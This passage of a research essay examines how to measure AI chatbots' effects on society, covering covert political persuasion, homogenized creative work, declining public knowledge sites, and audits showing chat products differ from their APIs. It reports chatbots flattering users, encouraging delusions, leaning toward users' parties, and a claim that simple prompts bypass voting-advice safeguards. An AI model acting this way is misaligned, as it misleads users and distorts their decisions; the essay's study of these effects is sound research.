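The formula also complicates Kalla's conclusion, because a small effect in a product that people already use can outweigh a large one in a conversation that hardly anyone joins. A one-point covert effect is much smaller than 21 points, but it doesn't require anyone to opt in. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, according to Pew figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). If all those chatbots argued covertly and shifted their users by one point, the average shift across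 all adults would be 0.5 points, twice the result for the texts. This would require several competing companies to promote the same position for two months without anyone noticing, and the true effect may be zero.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Campaigns have limited money, so they compare methods by cost. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign advertising. In the paper's survey experiments, a chatbot and a video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points roughly a month later.

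The researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms to find out what it costs to get someone to start a conversation. They paid $199.74 for 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including computing costs. If each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 points, persuading one person takes 20 conversations, at a cost of $74. Offering people $1 to chat reduced the cost per person persuaded to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a site for paid survey participants, reduced it to $48.

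The $100 figure for advertising assumes that only 1% of a video's effect in a survey survives in the real world, where people look away, while the chatbot is assumed to keep 100% of its survey effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts the researchers asked, and the median was 14%. With the median, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost to between $340 and $530, but that is probably too severe, since someone who has clicked on an advert and started typing is already paying attention. The paper acknowledges the uneven treatment, and also that its paid participants engaged more readily than people recruited through Meta. The ranking of the two methods is therefore much less certain than the dollar figures suggest. Both figures also count changed opinions on a policy as votes.

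Scale was a separate problem. The paid advert reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations (0.9%) in which the person wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would lead to about 57,000 being persuaded. Using Prolific's entire American membership of about 110,000 would lead to 5,500.

Models have improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. If the lasting effect of a conversation doubled, the cost per persuaded voter would halve, but the number of people willing to click on the advert would stay the same.

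### Voters who go looking for advice

There is little sign yet of mass persuasion outside the trials. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the ability shown in studies has not translated into real-world persuasion, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects this to be difficult. After the November midterms, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reported that foreign campaigns had struggled to find an audience. Three China-linked networks on X drew most of their attention from their own accounts. Campaigns and their allies spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts, mostly on the Republican side, but the Democrats won easily. This result is weak evidence about chatbots, because an election has no control group and watching a fake video differs from having a conversation.

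The better reason to expect change is that voters have started to turn to chatbots on their own. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that two in five Americans in a recent survey had used AI tools to look for election information. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that nearly 5% of British voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the local elections in May 2026, and that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so in October 2025. These rates are several times higher than the response to the Meta advert, and no campaign had to pay to bring these voters to a chatbot.

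Kalla's experiment doesn't cover people who ask for voting advice, since they have neither come across a covert argument nor accepted an invitation to be persuaded. NPR describes a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which told him it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by his own criteria. People like him may be unusually open to influence, because they haven't decided yet and often ask about minor races with little news coverage. In the *Nature* trials, people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade.

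The formula requires the effect per person, which nobody has measured against a control group. The direction of the effect matters as much as its size, because the shifts largely cancel in the vote totals if chatbots mostly strengthen whatever each user already leans towards, but add up if chatbots favour the same candidates for everyone. Some evidence for the second case comes from the Netherlands, where the data protection authority found that popular chatbots recommended two of 15 parties far too often.

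A chatbot can also affect an election without changing anyone's opinion. In tests of seven chatbots in October 2026, 5.9% of answers to questions about how to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The researchers tested only the answers, so it is unknown how many people missed a deadline as a result.

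## Effects that appear only across a whole society

Multiplying the effect per person by the number of people reached can miss three kinds of effect, because it treats a society as the sum of its members. A shift in opinion too small for an ordinary trial to detect may still decide a referendum. AI may improve each person's work while making people's work more alike, a change that no single person's results would show. AI may also affect people who never use it, because they talk to people who do and rely on the same forums and encyclopedias.

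### A small shift shared by everyone

Suppose opinions on a referendum follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint between support and opposition, and chatbots shift everyone's opinion by 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is half a point, too little for anyone to notice in themselves. But so many people are close to the midpoint that about 0.8% of the population crosses it. Among 50 million voters, 400,000 change sides, and the gap between the two sides changes by 1.6 percentage points.

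A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this shift at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula is n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², where n is the number of people per group and d is the shift in standard deviations.

| Shift in everyone's opinion | Share who cross the midpoint | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 7.9% | 390 |
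| 0.1 SD | 4.0% | 1,600 |
| 0.05 SD | 2.0% | 6,300 |
| 0.02 SD | 0.8% | 39,000 |
| 0.01 SD | 0.4% | 157,000 |

Halving the shift in opinion halves the number of people who change sides but quadruples the number of participants a trial needs to detect it. Kalla's eight-week field experiment, with 3,160 people in three groups, was far too small to detect a shift of 0.02. Measuring opinions beforehand reduces the number needed to about 14,000 per group if people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, but most researchers still couldn't afford a trial that large.

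The 0.8% figure rests on assumptions that favour the worry. If the average person is a full standard deviation from the midpoint, only about 0.5% cross it, and shifts in opposite directions cancel out. A typical national poll of 1,000 people can't reliably detect changes this small, because its margin of error is about three percentage points.

### Better stories, less variety

Weidinger and colleagues list growing sameness in knowledge and creative work among the risks that may emerge only at large scale. In an early experiment on this risk, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. One group had no help, another could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers could use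 AI.

Stories from writers offered one idea scored 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable a story was) than unaided stories. With up to five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%. The least creative writers gained most, and the most creative gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser also converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close it was to the average of the other stories in its group. On a 100-point scale, similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers could get one AI idea and by 0.72 when they could get up to five. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases were about a tenth of that range. Raters found individual AI-assisted stories more novel, but the collection was less varied. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer has a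 reason to accept help that leaves everyone with a narrower choice of stories.

Most later work also finds that AI makes ideas less diverse. A meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found that working with AI reduced the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an extreme case, a toy design experiment in which only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT were unique, compared with all of the human ones. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that as more people adopt AI, average quality rises and diversity falls. Diversity fell less when both the person and the AI contributed, but it was still lower than among people working without AI.

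How much AI makes people's work alike also depends on the stage at which they use it. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had 644 people invent metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some worked alone, some first saw five AI-written metaphors, and some wrote their own metaphor and had AI help only with explaining it. Among native English speakers, the average similarity of the metaphors was 0.421 without AI and 0.457 with AI ideas, on a scale where 1 means identical. With help only on the explanation, it was 0.426, statistically indistinguishable from no help. But when the researchers included the explanations in the comparison, that group's texts were also more alike, because people had explained their own ideas in a more uniform style.

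Some experiments found that AI did not make people's ideas converge, or that it made them more diverse. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more diverse after a model asked them questions instead of offering suggestions. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) found no loss of diversity when the suggestions came from deliberately varied AI characters, though the study was small. Both results suggest that convergence depends on the product's design and is most likely when many people take finished ideas from one narrow source. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) is harder to explain this way, because it found that high exposure to AI ideas made the whole pool of ideas more diverse. Time may also matter, since the research synthesis *Collective Cognition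 in Hybrid Groups* (2026) reports that mixed groups of people and AI can sustain diversity for more rounds than groups of AI alone.

Observational evidence is harder to interpret than experimental evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but samples of AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers. AI-assisted papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so this difference doesn't show that science as a whole narrowed by that much. Most of the data also predate chatbots, and scientists may choose AI because they already work on popular topics with plenty of data.

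### People who never use the AI

Someone who has never opened a chatbot can still pick up its phrases from a colleague or hear its arguments from a friend. AI can also change the public sources that everyone uses. An answer posted on Stack Overflow stays online and helps later visitors with the same problem, while a chatbot's private answer helps only the person who asked. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, point out that nobody in the community checks these private answers and that they are not added to a searchable archive.

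Kim and colleagues grouped Stack Overflow users by what they did before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After the release, people who had mainly asked questions asked fewer and posted more answers. Those answers increasingly resembled ChatGPT's, and the people who asked the questions accepted a smaller share of them. People who had mainly answered questions posted fewer answers. A count of all posts would not show this change in who was writing them.

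The mix of questions on Stack Overflow also shifted towards harder ones. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI classifier to grade 54,600 of the site's questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The fall in easier questions was concentrated in topics the site already covered extensively. This may do little harm while the old answers remain correct, but as programming tools change, a beginner without a chatbot may find only outdated answers.

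### What a standard trial assumes

A randomised trial measures the AI's full effect only if one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, an assumption statisticians call "no interference".

Suppose half the residents of a town get a chatbot that argues for a new park. Using it raises their support by 4 points, and the conversations it starts raise everyone's support by another 3. Users end up 7 points higher and non-users 3 points higher, so a trial comparing the two groups would measure an effect of 4 points. Multiplying that effect by the half of residents who use the chatbot gives an estimated average rise of 2 points, but the true average rise is 5.

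Interference can also make a trial's result too large. If half the applicants for a job use a chatbot to improve their applications, they may get more interviews at the expense of the other half. A trial would show a clear benefit, but if every applicant used the chatbot, the number of interviews would stay the same.

Online trials largely avoid interference by recruiting strangers who never meet. This gives a cleaner estimate of the direct effect but removes the conversations through which the AI's influence would spread to other people.

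### Staged rollouts

When a company launches a feature in one country before another, researchers can compare whole populations, including the effects people in each country have on one another. Google added AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, for all US users in May 2024 but began introducing them by default in the EU only in early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this delay to measure the effect on Wikipedia.

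Wikipedia's public traffic data record an article's language but not the reader's country. The researchers therefore compared English articles, which get about 40% of their traffic from the US, with the same articles in German and French. They followed about half a million pairs of articles for each comparison from December 2023 to December 2024. After the launch, visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones. That is about 100 million fewer visits a month. The drop was probably larger for searches that showed a summary, because these averages include many readers who never saw one.

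The main weakness of this method is the choice of comparison. The fall was 16.53% when measured against Japanese articles over a shorter period. The German and French results also depend on traffic in the different languages not drifting apart for other reasons. They remain statistically clear if later drift was up to 40% (German) or 35% (French) of the largest change before the launch, but larger drift could undermine them. The researchers couldn't use visits that came to Wikipedia from other websites as a control, because the summaries may have reduced traffic to those sites as well.

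Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan warn of a feedback loop in which having fewer readers gives people less reason to write the articles that AI summaries draw on. They measured the loss of readers but not whether people wrote fewer articles.

The same feature had the opposite effect on the discussion site Reddit. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compared ordinary Reddit communities with sexually explicit ones, which Google keeps out of its summaries. Daily comments in the ordinary communities rose by 12% relative to the explicit ones, with the largest gains in discussions of opinions and personal experience. Most of that extra gain disappeared after Google introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions on the search page. Because the effect of AI search on public knowledge varies by site and by search feature, a single figure for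 it would mean little.

### Bans and outages

Italy suddenly blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass the block rose.

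The ban is a poor measure of life without AI because people could still use AI tools. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that productivity immediately fell by only 8.7%, but notes that people who got round the ban would make its effect look smaller. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant also powered by OpenAI's technology, remained available.

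Bans and outages are most useful for studying effects that start and stop quickly, such as changes in a programmer's output. If a chatbot has changed people's politics over two years, a weekend without service won't reverse that change.

### Randomising whole groups

Researchers can deal with interference, where one person's use of AI affects other people, by assigning entire schools, towns or discussion groups to use the AI or go without it, so that the measured effect includes conversations within each group. They can also measure outcomes that belong to a group rather than to any individual. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) examines one such outcome, how far people in a discussion network sort themselves by opinion. AI assistance for individuals increased the separation between opinion groups, while what the paper calls "relational assistance"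 reduced it and kept more variety within the groups.

This method needs far more participants, because people in the same group resemble one another and each extra member adds less information. Suppose researchers want to detect the shift of 0.02 standard deviations using groups of 100, and 5% of the variation in opinion lies between groups. They would need almost six times as many people as in an ordinary trial, or about 2,300 groups in each arm of the trial. Group trials are much better suited to detecting large effects within a classroom or workplace than slight national shifts. Residents of different towns also talk to each other, so some interference remains.

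### Words and questions before and after ChatGPT

When a change has already reached a whole society, researchers often have to compare records from before and after it. One of the strongest studies of this kind, *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), tracks how often people say words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous". Its data now run to April 2026. Yakura and colleagues transcribed 931,450 podcast episodes and kept the 824,634 that sounded unscripted, to exclude speakers reading out AI-written text.

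The study compared each word with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT doesn't particularly favour and whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its control 13 to 18 months after the release, with a margin of error from 22% to 63%. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13. Repeating the analysis with false, earlier release dates showed no such rise.

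An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot could cause this. Participants played a picture game with a chatbot that used a particular synonym, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a short break, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed the pattern.

The effect on "delve" later reversed. Its use in science and technology podcasts fell to 15% below the control, after people had begun to recognise it as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI had released models that used it less. "Boast" and "meticulous" stayed more common. These words matter little in themselves, but they show that a chatbot's word choices can spread into ordinary speech. This is not evidence that political opinions spread the same way.

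Yakura and colleagues did not record which speakers used ChatGPT, so they can't separate its users from people who picked up the words from others. If ChatGPT also changed how often people used the comparison words, the estimates would be inaccurate. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), a smaller study of podcasts, likewise assumes that people who talk about technology have been exposed, directly or indirectly, to AI-written language.

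Testing earlier dates gave a much less reassuring result for studies of public knowledge. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the margin of error excluded any fall larger than 3.4%. AI-written posts increased too little to hide the 8.3% decline that an earlier study of Reddit reported.

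Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Different types of community were already diverging fast enough to produce false effects as large as the published ones. For example, posts in communities for casual curiosity fell by 18.3% after ChatGPT's release, but those communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year.

This is a serious problem for studies without a comparison group from the same period. The decline on Stack Overflow, which other researchers put at 14% to 25%, may still be real. Chatbots may replace programming answers more easily than advice on Reddit, and Han and colleagues found no similar change in Stack Overflow's topics when they ran their analysis on 2019–2022. Ibrahim and Zaki's main comparison also covers only the first six months, and they calculate that their method could reliably detect only declines of about 14% or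 more.

Comparisons within one site avoid some of this drift. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compares articles that resemble ChatGPT's answers with articles that don't. But if people stop visiting Wikipedia altogether, both kinds lose readers, and the comparison does not measure that shared loss.

### Simulated societies

A simulation can test conditions that nobody could impose on a country. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), even a politically neutral model shifted opinion more in simulated groups of like-minded people than in mixed groups. The paper's hypothesis is that this happened because the model introduced a view that those like-minded groups rarely heard. Yakura and colleagues used a simpler simulation to show how a word favoured by one highly connected source can spread to people who have no direct contact with it.

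Results like these depend on the rules researchers choose for how people influence one another. Another problem is that when simulations use language models as people, the simulated people are too alike. Dong and Yakura simulated every writer in their experiment, using details such as age, education and native language. The metaphors from their best simulation were only about 75% as diverse as those from people working without AI. A simulated society like this starts with less variety, so it could give a badly wrong estimate of how much AI reduces variety among real people.

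### Which AI caused the change?

Yakura and colleagues could link the rise of "delve" to ChatGPT because one model whose wording was unusual, GPT-3.5, dominated the market for about 18 months. People now use many models from several companies, and developers keep changing how those models write. A phrase that spreads today could come from any of these models, or from people who learned it in 2023.

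Convergence is even harder to attribute to a single chatbot. Dong and Yakura cite evidence that models from different companies give very similar answers to open-ended questions. If students' essays across a country grow more alike, banning one chatbot might change nothing, because students would switch to another that gives much the same advice. In that case, no single chatbot would be necessary for the effect, even though it would depend on chatbots as a group.

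For most society-wide changes, the evidence can support a claim about a type of product over a given period, such as chatbots in the two years after ChatGPT's release, but not about one company's model. The staged rollout of Google's AI Overviews allows a narrower claim because it isolates one feature from one company. It still doesn't separate the model's effect from the rest of the product's, and Google kept changing when the summaries appeared.

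## Does a finding about the model hold for the product?

Before the 2026 midterms, a design studio called Convovo used APIs to ask two language models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US races, and told them not to hedge. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. When Convovo put the same direct question to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok, both declined to recommend anyone. OpenAI objected that the API doesn't reflect what people experience when they ask ChatGPT. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads the studio, said simple prompts could get round the apps' safeguards and produce largely the same recommendations.

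Both may be right, because the 97% comes from a model under a forced choice and the refusal from a product. How far a finding about one applies to the other depends on what lies between the model and the user.

### What lies between the model and the user

When a researcher uses a model through the API, most of the product scaffold is missing or works differently. This table draws on a longer list in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026).

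| Component | In a chat product | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hidden instructions, sometimes from several companies | Usually only what the developer writes |
| Memory | Notes on earlier conversations and the user's own preferences | Only what the developer sends |
| Search and other tools | May start automatically | Off unless the developer turns them on |
| Routing | May depend on the account, the subscription or the subject | The developer names a model |
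| Settings | The company chooses the randomness and the reasoning time | The developer can adjust some of them |
| Filters and display | May change the reply, and add links and formatting | Plain text |

Companies add a lot to their models for elections. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes how OpenAI supplies ChatGPT with voting information from Democracy Works and live vote counts from the Associated Press. Anthropic's Claude shows a banner that points users to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service. A researcher who asks the model alone an election question will usually get none of this.

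Even so, most studies of chatbots use the API. A script can send thousands of prompts overnight, repeat them exactly and control the randomness of the answers. Testing a chat product is slow, and the company's terms may restrict automation. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and cut the 28,659 questions in six standard benchmarks to 858. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had research assistants copy every message into ChatGPT by hand.

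Testing through the API is appropriate for some purposes. If a newspaper builds its own chatbot on the API, a test that includes the newspaper's prompt and search tool would come close to what its readers get. The same result would be misleading if used to describe ChatGPT.

### One hidden instruction

The system prompt is the easiest hidden component to study because researchers can write one themselves. In a real product, though, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that the model's developer writes the first layer of the prompt and each business that builds on the model can add another. None of them can see what the others added, and the user sees none of it.

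Neumann and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by telling each one what kind of person it was talking to. They stated the person's group, such as Christians or socialists, either in the system prompt or in the user's message ("I am a Christian"). Each model then wrote 200 words about each of 50 groups, and a classifier scored how negative the descriptions were. They measured bias as the gap between the most and least negative descriptions of the same group across the different supposed readers.

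In five of the six models, the gap was wider when the detail was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-4o mini showed practically none. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who help preserve economic inequality. When the same detail was in the user's message, the model described them as people who draw ideas from both left and right.

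In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases for a scarce resource, such as an organ transplant. Naming the user's group changed some rankings, although the user's identity should have been irrelevant. In five of the six models, the rankings moved further from the default when the system prompt named the group.

The paper attributes these differences to the position of the information, but its two conditions also differed in wording. Only the system prompt told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", and that instruction could account for much of the difference. The cause hardly matters to someone auditing a product, because in either case text that the user can't read changed the answer.

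### Identical prompts by two routes

Wang and colleagues compared whole products with the models inside them. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to seven systems (two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini), five times through the API and five times through the chat website. Six of the nine benchmarks covered general abilities such as mathematics, science and common sense. The others covered social bias, specialist knowledge and flattery.

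The researchers tried to remove every difference they could between the API and the chat products. They turned off memory and tools, opened a new chat for every question and sent the paired prompts within seconds of each other. They couldn't turn off Gemini's web search, so they asked the model not to use it. The API still scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and all seven systems did worse in the chat product. The chat products were also slightly less consistent. When the researchers repeated a question, the two attempts were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the chat products and 96.9% through the API.

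The flattery benchmark matters most for claims about influence, and it had the largest gap between the API and the chat products. It uses posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each test pairs a post whose author the forum judged not at fault with a version rewritten so that the author is at fault. A model that sides with the author both times is agreeing with whoever asks. The seven systems did this in 21% of pairs through the API and 33% in the chat products. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 27% to 56%.

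API scores could also hide differences between products. The fast and thinking versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored within a point of each other on flattery through the API, but 12 points apart on the website. On the test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but worse in ChatGPT.

To make the API more like the product, Wang and colleagues added approximate, publicly circulating copies of the companies' system prompts to their API requests for five of the systems. Over 45 comparisons, the average size of the gap between API and product, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The flattery scores, where higher means less flattery, show why the average barely moved.

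| System | API | API with copied system prompt | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6 | 56.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |

Adding the copied system prompt brought GPT-5.4 Thinking's API results close to its product's but pushed Gemini's well past its product's. It moved GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude Opus further from their products. The copies may be incomplete or out of date, so the real system prompts could still explain much of the gap. The copied prompts also made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the products'. Changing the randomness and the reasoning time had little effect on accuracy, but the researchers tried this on only two benchmarks, and neither was the flattery test.

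Outsiders cannot confirm that the website and the API run the same version of a model, which is the audit's main weakness. Wang and colleagues matched them by name and documentation. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% on a test of common sense through the API and 75% in ChatGPT. A drop that large could mean the versions were different, in which case part of the gap would come from the model rather than the product scaffold. The researchers also used paid accounts, so the figures may not hold for free users. Even with these problems, the API score does not accurately describe the product, but both make it harder to say what caused the gap.

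### Twenty turns of delusion

Kirgis and colleagues studied longer conversations, after news reports of chatbots that had encouraged users' delusions. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using 14 opening messages with GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and ChatGPT. Kimi K2, an openly available model, played a trusting user willing to be led into delusional thinking. In one opening, the user has slept for two hours and reports that lifts keep stopping at the floor they were thinking of.

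Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. They rated each instance from 1 to 3 and could mark several in one reply. The table gives the average total per reply.

| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
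| Harmful behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Protective behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o's harmful score was 1.7 times as high through the API as in ChatGPT, so an API test would have made the product look worse than it was. GPT-5 scored slightly worse in ChatGPT, but the difference of 0.31 is smaller than either score's standard error and could easily be chance. API testing would also have overstated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, because GPT-5's harmful score was less than a sixth of GPT-4o's through the API but nearly a third in ChatGPT.

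The length of the test also mattered. At first, GPT-4o encouraged delusions and escalated the conversation much more through the API than in the product, but the gap narrowed as the conversations went on and closed after about 15 turns. A five-turn test would have suggested a much larger difference than a user would encounter in a long conversation.

The API results also changed over time. When the same 14 openings were run in mid-August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. By early October, the same API endpoint (the named address to which researchers send their requests) was producing more protective behaviour than harmful. GPT-4o's results had hardly changed. An AI model graded both runs, although human graders also found more protective than harmful behaviour in October. OpenAI describes the GPT-5 endpoint as pointing to the version that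 ChatGPT currently uses, so it may have updated the model behind it. A researcher who cited the August result in October would have been wrong about how the model behaved, including whether harmful or protective behaviour was more common.

Each combination of model and route had only 14 conversations, and the grading was difficult. The two assistants' overall scores had a correlation of 0.52, but their scores for harmful advice had a correlation of only 0.09. The main results were the same with either assistant's grades or the AI's. A simulated user may also steer a conversation differently from a real person in distress.

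The way requests reach the model is another possible source of error. Kirgis and colleagues used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, stopped using OpenRouter for a separate audit because scores obtained through it differed by up to 10 points out of 100 from scores obtained through the companies' own APIs. Some of GPT-4o's gap might therefore come from OpenRouter.

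### Why no fixed correction works

Researchers can't reliably estimate a chat product's score by subtracting a fixed amount from the model's API score, because the gap varies between products. On the flattery benchmark, products scored an average of 11.9 points worse than the API. Subtracting that average predicts a score of 60.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose product scored 44.2, and 55.7 for GPT-5.3 Instant, whose product scored 70.6.

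The gap between product and API can also run in either direction. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the chat product did better than the API in only seven of 63 comparisons, and clearly better in only two. But Kirgis and colleagues found a large gap in the product's favour for GPT-4o. A researcher who concluded from the first audit that products flatter users more than their APIs do would have corrected the second audit's API results for GPT-4o in the wrong direction.

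Scarso and colleagues found reversals in one audit. They asked chatbots to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of the claim that ethnic groups share genetic interests that migration erodes. Evolutionary biologists reject this claim.

| System and date | API | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, November 2025 | 34.7 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, February 2026 | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, November 2025 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
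| Grok 4.1 Fast, February 2026 | 75.0 | 5.5 |

The last figure is an average of 15 answers, 13 of which were zero, and Scarso and colleagues consider it a malfunction rather than a judgement. The audit used a single disputed claim, so it is better evidence that the gap changes direction than of its usual size. It also found an unannounced change that monitoring only the API would have missed. In late October 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the website ranged from 10 to 92, averaging 33. Two weeks later they had settled at about 71, while the API's average stayed at 25.

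A correction would therefore need a separate measurement for each system, behaviour and period, which requires testing the product anyway.

### Memory in people's own accounts

Most regular users have a history with the chatbot, which a new account with memory turned off lacks. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, researchers at Princeton University tested whether that history changes the chatbot's political answers. They published preliminary results on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP).

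The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Participants first described their politics to the researchers, who didn't share this with ChatGPT. A browser extension then used each participant's own account to send ChatGPT questions about candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote. It sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, the repeats show how much answers vary when the memory setting stays the same.

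Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told which answers had used memory. An answer with memory and an answer without it differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers with the same memory setting did, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party.

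These units describe the slant of ChatGPT's answers. They can't be compared with the 0.034 standard deviations in Kalla's experiment, which describe people's attitudes.

The lean was subtle. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and neither its tone nor the political leaning of its sources changed noticeably. The shift also appeared in the order in which answers named the candidates, a measure that didn't depend on the AI judges. With memory on, the share of answers to Democrats that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48%. For Republicans, both this change and the overall shift were small and statistically unclear.

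An ordinary bias test would miss this effect even if it used the real product. A blank account has no party for the answers to lean towards, and a test that averaged across all users would find almost no change, because answers to Democrats moved 0.11 standard deviations towards the Democratic side and answers to Republicans moved 0.08 towards the Republican side.

The effect was also less clear when the researchers repeated the audit with 167 users about a week after the election. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports a lean of 0.08 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). This is close enough to the earlier estimate that a small real effect remains plausible.

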